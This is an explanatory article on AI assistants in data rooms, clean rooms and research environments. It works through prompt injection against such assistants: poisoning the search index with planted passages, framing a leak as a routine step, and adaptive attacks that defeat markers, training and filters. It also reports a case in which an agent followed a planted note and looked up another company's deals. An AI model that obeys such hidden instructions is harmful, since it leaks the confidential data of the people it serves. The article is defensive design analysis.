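# AI systems in data rooms and clean rooms: prompt injection, data leakage and tool permissions

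## Data rooms, clean rooms and the AI systems used in them

Virtual data rooms, data clean rooms and trusted research environments are computer systems that let outsiders work with confidential data while its owner keeps control of it. A virtual data room is an access-controlled online store of confidential documents, which companies open mainly when they are up for sale or raising money. In a data clean room, organisations analyse their combined data through permitted queries without seeing each other's records. A trusted research environment is a secure system where approved researchers analyse sensitive records, such as hospital data, and take out only checked results. The three come from different fields and follow different rules, but putting an AI system into any of them raises much the same problem. All three can be called "restricted environments".

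AI systems are already used in these rooms. *Model context protocol in M&A* (2026), a guide to mergers and acquisitions (M&A) from the data room vendor Datasite, describes assistants that answer questions across a room's files, summarise long documents and draft replies to bidders. The older rules for these environments were designed for human readers, who take days to read a few hundred documents and can lose their jobs for misusing them, whereas a language model can read the same documents in minutes and has no job to lose.

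### Company sales and the clean team

Before buying a company, the buyer examines it in a process called due diligence. The seller puts contracts, accounts, staff records and similar documents into a data room and gives each bidder's people access to part of it. Much of the work of running the room is limiting what each party can see. Datasite notes that a buyer should not see the seller's internal papers, one bidder should not see another's questions, and a lender should not be able to query every folder.

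Limits like these mostly protect the seller's bargaining position. When the buyer is also a competitor, the law adds another limit, because the two companies remain independent and must go on competing until the deal closes. Many deals never close, and a buyer that has studied a rival's price list cannot forget it. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) explains that, to keep prices up together, firms need a common understanding of what to charge, a way to notice when one of them undercuts the others, and a credible threat of retaliation. Knowing each other's prices and customer terms makes all of that easier, even if nobody proposes a cartel.

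EU law treats information as commercially sensitive if it can reduce uncertainty about how the market works. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) lists prices, costs, capacity, production and plans to enter or leave a market. The courts presume that a firm that receives such information from a competitor and stays in the market takes it into account. The firm can rebut this presumption by publicly distancing itself from the exchange or by reporting it to the authorities. So an assistant that shows a rival's prices to a sales manager may create a legal problem before the manager does anything with them.

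An American case shows how someone can misuse a data room without breaking into it. In July 2021 the oil producer Verdun agreed to buy a competitor, EP Energy, for about $1.4 billion. The Department of Justice's complaint, *United States of America v. XCL Resources Holdings, LLC* (2025), alleges that two days later a Verdun employee responsible for sales and marketing used information from EP's virtual data room to suggest changes to EP's customer prices. His counterpart at EP allegedly kept consulting him while she negotiated new contracts and got his approval for them. He had access to the data room, which, according to the complaint, lacked proper safeguards on who could see the information or how they could use it.

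The companies settled for about $5.7 million in total without admitting the allegations. The Department of Justice's *Oil Companies to Pay Record Civil Penalty* describes the sum as a record for illegal coordination before a merger. The sum doesn't show what the penalty for misusing a data room alone would be, because the complaint covered much other conduct, including a halt of several weeks that Verdun's sister company XCL imposed on EP's drilling. The proposed judgment lets the companies share sensitive information for customary due diligence, but only under the supervision of antitrust counsel and under an agreement that keeps it from employees directly responsible for marketing, pricing or selling a competing product.

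That exclusion is the idea behind the clean team: the few people allowed to see a competitor's sensitive information during a deal, who pass on only approved summaries. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advise companies to keep anyone responsible for competitive planning, pricing or strategy off the team, and to have outside counsel vet each member, including late additions. The members are usually external lawyers, accountants and consultants with a few internal specialists, according to Euronext's *What is a Clean Room?*, a data-room vendor's glossary entry. They work in a separate set of folders, where the system logs each document they open and can cut off their access after a set time. (Vendors call this fenced-off area a "clean room", which invites confusion with the data clean rooms of the advertising trade.)

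The seller puts its price agreements into the restricted folders, and the clean team reads them, does the calculations and writes a report. If the report will go to the buyer's managers, FTC staff want the customers' identities hidden, the figures combined and counsel to read it first. The managers might learn that the twenty largest customers bring in 40% of revenue at a healthy margin, but not what any one of them pays.

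Recent economic research reviewed by the OECD finds that aggregated data can still help firms coordinate if it lets them guess precisely enough what a rival is doing. The business group BIAC complains in *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) that the US Department of Justice withdrew its long-standing "safe harbor" guidance in 2023, and that the EU's guidelines of the same year offer no safe harbor either. US agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. For now, counsel has to judge each summary in its market, and no one can configure an assistant with a threshold that makes its output lawful. The EU guidelines do recognise clean teams. The law firm Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* explains that they took the idea from merger practice and allow it for other kinds of cooperation between competitors too.

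FTC staff advise sellers to consider whether bidders could combine separate documents to recover information the seller meant to hide. This advice matters more when there is an AI system in the data room. For example, a bidder may be able to work out a unit price from a delivery schedule in one folder and an invoice total in another. Few people would look for that pair among thousands of files, but an AI assistant with a good search tool can find it while answering an innocent question.

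### Joint analysis in data clean rooms

Data clean rooms are cloud services in which companies exchange and analyse data under rules that limit its use. The FTC gives the example of a newspaper and a grocery store that want to know whether an advertisement worked. The newspaper knows which subscribers saw it, and the store knows who bought the product. Neither wants to give the other its customer lists, and privacy law may forbid sharing them.

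Suppose both load their tables into the clean room. Each replaces its customers' e-mail addresses with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for a given address, so the software can match the two tables without showing anyone the addresses. An analyst then runs a query that the parties have permitted. It counts the subscribers who did and did not see the advertisement and calculates the share of each group that bought the product. If the shares are 4% and 3%, the companies learn that subscribers who saw the advertisement bought the product at a higher rate, ideally without learning anything about any individual shopper.

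How well a data clean room protects data depends on the product and its settings. The Markup's *What Are Data Clean Rooms?* (2023) points out that there is no single standard. Common features include limits on the types of query, the level of detail, and who has access and for how long. Some products also add random noise to the results. According to the documentation of Snowflake, a cloud data company, the founder of a collaboration fixes its members and their roles at the start, and each data provider chooses which columns to share. Analysts run queries approved in advance, called templates, and adding a template later requires the consent of every member it affects. A provider may also let analysts write their own queries. Protection then depends on the policies the provider has attached to the data, such as a rule that every group in a result must contain at least five rows.

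Some critics think the term "clean room" overstates what the technology does. Jeffrey Chester, who heads the Center for Digital Democracy, an American consumer group, calls clean rooms "a tactic to convince uninformed regulators" in AdExchanger's *The FTC Thinks Data Clean Rooms May Have A Few Dusty Corners*. Chester is an advocate judging a whole industry, and a strictly configured clean room can do what its operator promises. But his warning is fair, because anyone who plans to connect an AI system to a clean room cannot tell from the name alone which queries it will refuse.

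### Trusted research environments

Researchers who study disease or schooling often need records of individuals, because totals hide the patterns they study. Trusted research environments provide these records in a controlled setting, and are widely used in the United Kingdom. DARE UK, a programme that supports these environments, surveyed 63 organisations in 2025 and found that together they support nearly 7,000 active projects a year, with data from areas such as health, education and social care. Some environments are now being extended so that researchers can train AI models in them.

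Many of them organise their rules around the Five Safes, a framework that came out of the UK's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. It breaks the decision to grant access into five questions. For a study of whether a blood-pressure drug makes elderly patients fall more often, they run roughly as follows:

- Safe projects: is this a lawful and worthwhile use of patients' records? A study of side effects probably is. A drug company's search for sales leads is not.
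- Safe people: have the researchers had training in confidentiality, and have they signed an agreement with penalties for breaking it?
- Safe data: does the extract leave out names and addresses, and does it contain only the variables the study needs? Age in years may do where a date of birth would help identify someone.
- Safe settings: does the computing environment prevent copying and downloading, and does it block or restrict the internet?
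- Safe outputs: could a reader learn about an individual from the results? A table showing that one woman over 95 in a small town had a fall may identify her, so a checker would hold it back.

The answers affect one another. Strong controls on the setting and the outputs can justify giving researchers more detailed data, while a file for open publication has to be safe by its contents alone. An AI assistant doesn't fit neatly under one heading. It is software, so it belongs to the setting, but it also reads records and writes up results as a researcher would, without having signed an agreement. An approval panel that assesses it under only one heading will miss part of the risk.

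In all three environments, the data stays inside, users can perform only certain operations on it, and someone or something checks the results before they leave.

| | Virtual data room | Data clean room | Trusted research environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Contracts, accounts and other papers of a company for sale | Customer and sales records of two or more organisations | Records of individuals, such as patients or pupils |
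| Who must not see what | The buyer's sales and pricing staff must not see a competitor's prices | Each organisation must not see the other's individual records | Researchers must not see names; outsiders must not see any record |
| Permitted operations | Reading and searching the folders open to the user | Running permitted queries | Analysing an approved extract in a locked workspace |
| Check on results | Counsel reads the clean team's reports | Software enforces group sizes and may add noise | Trained staff review each result |

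Unlike the other two, a data room lets its users read the documents themselves, and they still remember what they read after they leave. It therefore depends more on choosing the right readers, and those readers now include an AI assistant.

### How an AI system answers a question

In a hypothetical sale, a buyer is examining a competitor whose data room holds 4,000 documents, 60 of them for the clean team only. The room also contains a table of the competitor's 1,200 customers and the price each one pays, which the buyer's sales staff must not see. The buyer's people have an AI assistant that can search and open the documents, query the table, draft a report and post questions to the seller.

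A lawyer on the clean team asks it: "Which customers can cancel if the company is sold, and do they pay more than the average?"

The simplest kind of assistant would use retrieval-augmented generation, which means searching a document collection and giving the passages found to a language model, which answers from them. The preparation happens in advance. Software cuts the 4,000 documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, and a second, smaller model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training has shaped that model so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When the question comes in, the software converts it to a vector *q* in the same way and compares it with each passage's vector *d*, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

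similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

A score near 1 means a passage and the question are close in meaning, and a score near 0 means they have little to do with each other. Because passages are matched by meaning, the search can find a clause headed "change of control" even if the lawyer never used the phrase. The software takes the ten or twenty highest-scoring passages, often adds some from an ordinary keyword search, and places them in the model's input with the question.

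One round of retrieval will not answer her question, however. Twenty passages may cover only some of the relevant contracts, and the prices are in a table. So the assistant is an agent: a language model that works in a loop, choosing tools to call and using their results to choose the next step. The model itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out, such as a search, a query or a message. The lawyer's request might go like this:

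1. The application sends the model her question, the operator's standing instructions and a description of the five tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call that asks for a search on termination rights after a sale. The software runs the search and adds the passages it finds to the model's input.
3. Several passages break off in the middle of a clause, so the model calls for the full contracts, and the software opens them.
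4. With a list of customers who can cancel, the model requests their average price from the table, and the average for all 1,200.
5. One contract refers to an annex that is not in the room. The model drafts a question about it, and the software posts the question to the seller.
6. The model writes a section of the report with references to the contracts. It asks for no more tools, and the loop ends.

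Software stands between each request in this loop and its effect, and it can block the request. For example, if the user were a sales manager, the program that opens documents could reject the same call. The loop's weakness is its input, which by step 4 contains the operator's instructions, the lawyer's question and long stretches of contracts that other people wrote, all as one run of text. The model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from quotations, so text in the input can make it follow an attacker's instructions, which is called prompt injection.

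Step 5 also carries a risk because the message goes to the seller, and even a harmless question reveals what the buyer is worried about.

Until recently, connecting a model to these tools required a custom connector for each pairing of AI application and business system, so ten of each could need a hundred connectors. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, reduces this to one connector per application and one per system. A small program called a server sits in front of the data room and provides a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it takes. The AI application fetches the list and gives it to the model. When the model writes a tool call, the application passes it to the server, which runs it and returns the result.

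The protocol standardises the connection and leaves permissions to the systems behind it. Datasite, which sells data rooms, makes the same point and concludes that a deal team needs a purpose-built one. Unless the server identifies the person behind each request and checks their rights, a request to open one of the 60 restricted documents looks the same whether it comes from the clean team's lawyer or the sales manager's assistant.

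### Who could cause a leak

Setting controls for such a system starts with identifying whose actions they must withstand. The invented sale has five possibilities, most of which have a counterpart in the other two environments.

- Someone who supplies documents. This could be the seller, its advisers or a customer whose letters are in the files. They need no access to the assistant, because it comes to their text. The secrets at risk include the buyer's own: its draft report may say what it thinks the company is worth, and the same assistant can post messages to the seller. In a hospital's records, the equivalent is anyone whose words end up in a free-text note.
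- An authorised user who asks for too much. The Verdun employee is the model here. He may be malicious, or he may simply be a sales manager who wants to do his job well and finds that the assistant will tell him things the folders would not. Several modest questions can also add up to an answer that nobody would have approved.
- An outside attacker, who steals a password or finds a flaw in the software. A patient one may get a document into the seller's files before the data room even opens.
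- A software or model supplier. If the model runs on another company's servers, the passages from the contracts travel there, and copies may stay in its logs. The supplier of a tool server also writes the descriptions that the model reads. An honest supplier can still suffer a break-in.
- The AI system, by mistake. It may quote a restricted contract in a report meant for the whole deal team, or name a customer in what should have been an anonymous summary.

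The last needs no attacker and no bad motive, so vetting people does little to prevent it. A company also may not be able to avoid liability by blaming the software. According to the European Union's summary of its competition guidelines, firms engaged in illegal pricing cannot escape liability on the ground that an algorithm set the prices, because the algorithm remains under their control, just as an employee or a consultant does. The rule concerns pricing tools, but a regulator would have little reason to be more lenient about an assistant that passed a rival's prices to the sales department.

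## How instructions hidden in documents take over an AI system

Anyone whose documents reach the hypothetical data room can try a prompt injection on the buyer's assistant, and the lawyer who asked the assistant a question may never see the injected instructions. Security researchers call this kind of prompt injection indirect because the attacker's text is in content the model reads while working.

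The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Developers first tried to stop it by adding short instructions to the model's input, but attackers soon learned to cancel these with their own instructions, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recount in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the application itself fetches the attacker's text. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, now puts prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models.

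### Why a model confuses quotations with commands

The operator's instructions, the lawyer's question and the contract passages reach the model as a single run of text. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model calculates a probability for each possible next token from all the tokens so far:

P(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. It produces tool calls the same way it produces the report's sentences. The calculation has no separate input for commands, so a token from a customer's letter can change what the model writes next, just as a token from the operator's rules can.

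Developers use special tokens to label each stretch of text with a role, such as operator instructions, user message, model reasoning or tool output. They train the model to follow the user and to treat tool output as information. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and the model may give more weight to other clues about who is speaking.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role labels matter. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each token. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on these activations to estimate which role the model assigns to a piece of text. Because the wording was the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels.

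The researchers then applied the probe to a real conversation. With the correct labels, it rated the model's reasoning 85% likely, on average, to be reasoning. Without any labels, the figure was 83%. When they labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, the figure was still 85%, and the probe rated the reasoning only 2% likely to be the user's. A test on four openly available models was closer to what happens in a data room. The researchers took users' messages from 200 conversations and relabelled them as tool output, which is how a contract reaches an assistant. The probes still rated the messages 76% to 88% likely to be the user speaking.

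To see whether this confusion leads to leaks, the researchers hid a command in web pages that an agent had to summarise. The command was always to send a secret file to an outside server, but they framed it in 212 ways, sometimes by simply claiming that the user had written it. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group that the probe rated least like the user's words, and 70% of the time in the group rated most like them.

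A framing might raise both the probe's score and the model's compliance for some other reason, so this result does not prove the cause. A second experiment, in which the researchers planted forged reasoning that imitated the model's own style, gives stronger evidence. The forgeries succeeded about as often with absurd justifications as with plausible ones (60% and 63%). When the researchers rephrased them to remove the style but keep the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%, so the style mattered far more than the argument. The probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest current models may distinguish roles better.

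The same study found that the later a piece of text came in the input, the less the model represented it as coming from the operator, whatever its label. A confidentiality rule at the end of several pages of standing instructions may therefore have less effect than one at the top.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Software has had a similar problem before. Many websites keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a carelessly written program builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare because programmers can prevent them with parameterised queries. The program gives the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank, so the database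 never treats that text as part of the command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. A database handles commands and values by different rules, so software can enforce the difference between them, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. A developer can write a template with a blank for the contract passage, but once filled in, the passage becomes part of the same token sequence as the instructions. In his view, training, marking and detection are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none.

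David C suggests a different comparison, with what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. The buyer's assistant fits this description because it is allowed to read the buyer's draft report, which the seller is not, and it also reads documents that the seller can write. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

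Nobody can yet rule out a full fix, and Ye and colleagues list cleaner separation of roles inside the model as an open research question. For now, though, a parameterised query protects a database even against malicious inputs that nobody has thought of yet, while a low attack success rate against a language model reflects only the attacks that somebody tried.

### What an attack on the data room requires

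Suppose the seller is after the valuation in the buyer's draft report. A hidden instruction to work the figure into the assistant's next question to the seller would do the job, provided that a document containing it enters the room, the search retrieves it for something the buyer's people ask, and the model obeys. The chance of success on a given question is a product:

P(success) = P(enters) × P(retrieved, if it has entered) × P(obeyed, if retrieved)

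A dishonest seller fills the data room itself, so the first factor is 1. A customer or supplier depends on its letter ending up in the files, and an outsider has to get a document into them. In a data clean room, the instructions may be in a column of product reviews or campaign names that an agent reads with the results.

People who read every document before the room opens can still miss hidden instructions, because they see the page as displayed, while the software extracts all the characters in the file. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV to influence an automated screening system. The operator can find such text by comparing the extracted text with the displayed page, but this will not reveal an instruction printed in ordinary type on page 212 of a supply agreement.

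### Poisoning the search index

The assistant's search gives the model only the passages most similar to the question, perhaps twenty of them, so most documents in a large room never come up for a given question. An attacker who can write to the room can't change the similarity formula or the other passages, but only needs to write a passage that scores higher than the twentieth-best of the others. Writing passages for this purpose is called index poisoning.

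A planted passage can outrank a genuine clause in an ordinary contract. A genuine clause on cancellation often shares its passage with notice periods, governing law and invoicing, so its vector reflects a mixture of subjects. It might score 0.62 against the lawyer's question, while a planted passage that discusses only customers' rights to cancel after a sale might score 0.80. If the search returns the twenty best passages and the twentieth scores 0.66, it will include the planted passage but not the genuine clause. The attacker doesn't need the lawyer's exact words, because the search matches meaning.

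A buyer's questions are easy to guess because buyers ask much the same things in every deal, such as who can cancel a contract, which lawsuits are pending and who owns the patents. A seller can plant a passage to match each question. An agent makes this easier still, because it searches several times for one request and often opens the whole document after finding a promising passage. The passage that matches the search can then be harmless, with the instruction many pages later.

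Poisoning works best when few genuine documents compete with the planted ones. A question about an unusual licence may have only one relevant contract, while a question about cancellation may have hundreds. An attacker can also do damage without any instruction by planting enough false passages to fill most of the twenty places. These push out the genuine documents, so the model summarises false ones.

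The operator can make poisoning harder by recording who supplied each passage and limiting how many passages one document or supplier can contribute to a search. Before the room opens, it can also run the standard due diligence questions and check any passage that ranks high for several unrelated questions. A person has to read the passages this finds, because some will come from honest documents, such as a seller's summary of its contracts, which is relevant to nearly every question.

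### When the model obeys

Once the planted text is in the model's input, whether the model follows it depends largely on the wording. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent a made-up secret, a rule against sending it anywhere but one trusted address, and the task of summarising a web page that contained an injection. OpenAI's gpt-4o, a model from 2024, leaked nothing in ten kinds of openly worded attack. When they presented the same leak as a routine technical step, the model leaked the secret in 40% of trials, including every trial for two of the wordings.

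The confidentiality rule made little difference. In the reworded trials of a second run, gpt-4o leaked the secret about 32% of the time with the rule and 38% without it, a gap smaller than the variation between identical runs. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model took the attacker's text as part of the task, rather than weighing the rule and deciding to break it. Banning the model from sending the secret "in any form" and listing forbidden methods reduced leaks to zero, but keeping the list and removing that phrase raised them to 49%. Operators should not rely on a protection that depends so much on a few words.

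Copying a successful attack is also much easier than inventing one. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 pages from scratch around new pretexts, and all 130 trials failed. Some of the same pretexts succeeded up to 60% of the time when the researchers put them into a page that already worked. An attacker could therefore adapt a single effective document leaked from one deal for use in another.

The six models they tested are old, five of them are small, and the agent took only one step, so the percentages are a poor guide to how an assistant bought today would behave. But newer models can still fail in this way. Reco, a security vendor, planted a fake internal note in a customer record and had a sales agent running Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, read the record. The agent had instructions to treat such fields as data and never follow directions in them, but it followed the note and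 looked up another company's deals. Reco sells security products and this is one selected case, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

### Marking, training and filters

Operators and AI companies have three main ways to make a model less likely to obey. They can mark the untrusted text, train the model to ignore instructions in it, or scan the text with a separate filter. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences of these and related kinds, some of them against users' own attempts to misuse a model. They used software that proposes an attack, observes the result and revises the attack, with plenty of computing power. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their designers' own tests. Against attackers who adapted,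 the rate for most of them was above 90%. (The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal.)

An application can put special markers in the input to separate instructions from data, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. With these defenses, the success rate of a fixed set of known attacks was as low as 1%. Attack software that adapted to the defenses succeeded more than 95% of the time, and human competitors found 265 ways past the markers and 178 past the repeated request. A common trick was to present the malicious step as something the assistant had to do before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the request does not prevent this. The role-confusion study suggests a more basic problem, which is that the model weighs markers, like other labels, against the style of the text. David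 C still recommends marking as a way to make attacks harder, which seems right because it is so easy to add.

Developers train a model to resist injection by showing it many examples of injected text and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. Meta SecAlign, an openly available model trained this way, had allowed 2% of the attacks in a standard test, but an adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time. Rahman and Kim tried a related model, SecAlign, on their reworded pages, and it leaked in 32.5% of trials, against 21% for the same model without the training. The difference is too close to the variation between runs to show that training made things worse, but there was no sign that it helped. The trained model did block a textbook injection in all 20 trials, but that resistance didn't extend to a leak that looked like routine work.

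A filter is a second model that reads the text and flags anything that looks like an attack. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters. Three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Many of the successful attacks read like ordinary company procedures, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text. This would be a particular problem in a data room, because contracts contain many instructions about who must notify whom and where to send money.

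Rahman and Kim got a much better result from a filter whose instructions they wrote specifically for this type of attack. It caught all 80 of their reworded pages and flagged none of the clean ones. They call this an upper bound because they tailored the instructions and did not try to hide the attacks from the filter. I don't expect the result to hold against an attacker who tries to hide the attacks.

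Scanning is still worthwhile in a data room because most documents arrive before the bidders do, which leaves time to check flagged files. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of files would send 40 of the 4,000 to a person, at most a day's work. Nasr and colleagues also think filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, though combining several filters did not stop the attacks they designed themselves.

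How far these results apply depends on what the attacker can see. The attack software learned from each failure, and in the filter tests it also received the filter's confidence score. A customer who hides an instruction in a letter without testing it first gets no such feedback. A seller, however, could rent the same assistant as the buyer and test the attack on a mock data room. In the real deal, the buyer's questions would then show the seller whether the attack had worked.

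### Success rates in 2026

AI companies report much lower attack success rates for their newest models. Most of the figures come from system cards, in which companies describe their tests of new models, and from benchmarks by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed results, so most of the evidence concerns its Claude models. Two news outlets, The Decoder and VentureBeat, reported the older results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers a model from July 2026. Digital Applied (2026), an agency, summarises the June card, and *Prompt Injection Robustness* contains notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview.

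| Claude model | Test | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Mythos Preview | Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute, 19 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
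| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% | The Decoder |

On the same Gray Swan test, the rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Fable 5's rate was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, in a test where the attacker could adapt, so its result deserves more weight than one from fixed attacks. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how often a current Claude model will fail, but their failure is still a good reason to distrust any low figure from a test in which the attacker could not adapt.

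Results for one kind of work don't transfer to another. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when it controlled a screen, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, and 57.1% of the time even with extra safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates in OpenAI's tests when attacks come directly through chat and higher rates when they come through tools and outside content, the route that matters in a data room.

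Newer models are not always better at resisting prompt injection. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, while *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes the model and its safeguards as less effective at blocking prompt injection. Both can be right, because Anthropic's summary places Mythos 5 between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from September describes its successor, Mythos 5.1, as the company's most robust model on the external benchmark, but also as somewhat readier than Opus 5 to accept unverifiable claims of authorisation, which is a weakness in an assistant that reads other people's documents.

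If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a system will meet, zero successful attacks would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence. Real attackers do not choose their attacks at random, so even that limit may not hold. Results also depend on the product around the model. Rahman and Kim tried some of their pages on the ChatGPT product and saw no leaks in 48 trials, although gpt-4o leaked every time on some of those pages when they accessed the model directly. They could not tell which part of the product made the difference. A buyer should therefore ask for results on the whole assistant, tested with documents and tools like the buyer's own.

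### What repetition does to a low rate

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes one half at the 69th attempt.

In a data room, the attacker may get those attempts without doing anything further, because each time the assistant reads the planted passage counts as one. A deal team may ask hundreds of questions. If the assistant reads the passage for 30 of them, the chance of at least one success is 26%. If index poisoning raises the number to 100, the chance is 63%.

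The formula also shows why it matters whether a published success rate is per attempt or per scenario. If 0.41% of single attempts succeed, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, the same attacker would succeed in about one scenario in 240. Anyone comparing two assistants should ask the suppliers which rate they measured.

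Real attempts are not independent, because they share a model, a document and a set of tools. In an extreme case, 1% of planted documents always work and the rest never do. The average success rate is 1%, but reading one randomly chosen document 100 times still gives only a 1% chance of success. When the success rate *p* varies across situations, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts averages 1 − E[(1 − *p*)ⁿ], where E means the average over situations. This is never higher than the result of putting the average *p* into the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

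Against Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would succeed within ten attempts in 38% of cases and within a hundred in 99%. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%, so the attack evidently never worked in some situations, however often the attacker tried.

An attacker who learns from failed attempts can instead raise the figure. Rahman and Kim rewrote one attack in five ways, and the versions succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, with an average of 52%. Three independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 89% of the time. Three different versions did so about 96% of the time, because the attacker never repeats a wording that has failed. Five versions are a small sample, but the reason applies generally. Failed attempts can also expose an attacker, so David C advises operators to log and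 investigate failed tool calls.

In a single deal, shared weaknesses often help the defender, because a malicious document that fails once will probably fail again. They are more dangerous for a vendor that runs the same assistant in a thousand data rooms, since a document that works in one may work in many of the others.

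## Deciding which powers one AI session may combine

Even well-defended models follow some hidden instructions, so whoever sets up the buyer's assistant has to decide what it may do after reading a document that could contain one. The decision applies to a session, meaning one run of the assistant that starts with an empty input. Text the assistant reads usually stays in that input until the session ends, so an instruction in the first contract can still affect the twentieth tool call.

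### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining three powers in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Such an agent can read an attacker's instruction, fetch a secret and send it out. Removing any one of the three powers stops the theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such attacks, which the vendors usually fixed by blocking the route by which data could leave. But vendors can't do this for customers who combine tools themselves, as the Model Context Protocol encourages them to. Tools that may be harmless separately, such as one that reads letters and one that sends messages, can become dangerous when connected to the same agent.

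Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three properties, a person must approve its actions or something equally reliable must check them. "Changing state" means altering anything outside the model, such as a file or a booking, so Meta's rule covers sabotage as well as theft. An agent that reads contracts and can overwrite the buyer's report has all three properties, even if it can't send messages.

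### The five tools of the buyer's assistant

| Tool | Brings in untrusted text | Reaches private data | Changes or sends something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search documents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open documents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Query the price table | Yes, in names and comments | Yes | No |
| Draft the report | Yes, if the draft quotes the room | Yes, including the valuation | Yes |
| Post questions to the seller | Yes, in the replies | No | Yes |

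The buyer should treat everything the seller uploads as untrusted, along with any of the buyer's own notes that quote it, even though nothing in the room comes from the open internet and every user has logged in. A login identifies the person who uploaded a file, but that person may not have written it and may not be honest. Access controls limit who can open the documents but don't affect what the documents contain. The seller's interests also conflict with the buyer's over the price.

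The second column depends on who receives the information. Sending the seller a clause from a contract reveals nothing, because the seller already has the contract. The assistant must keep the buyer's valuation from the seller, and the competitor's price table from the buyer's sales staff.

The tools could therefore be divided between two sessions. A research session could search and open documents, query the table and write a draft that only the clean team's lawyer can see. A hidden instruction might spoil the draft, but the session would have no tool for sending the valuation to the seller. A separate session for questions could open the seller's documents and post questions to the seller, but could not open the buyer's draft or notes. At most, it could reveal the lawyer's request and whatever the seller could infer from her choice of documents.

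The division works only if no text passes between the sessions unchecked. If the question session starts with a summary from the research session, that summary may pass on both the valuation and the hidden instruction. Meta allows an agent to change its powers partway through a session if the change breaks the path from untrusted text through private data to an outside effect. For example, the assistant could post its questions first, then permanently lose the ability to post when it opens the buyer's draft.

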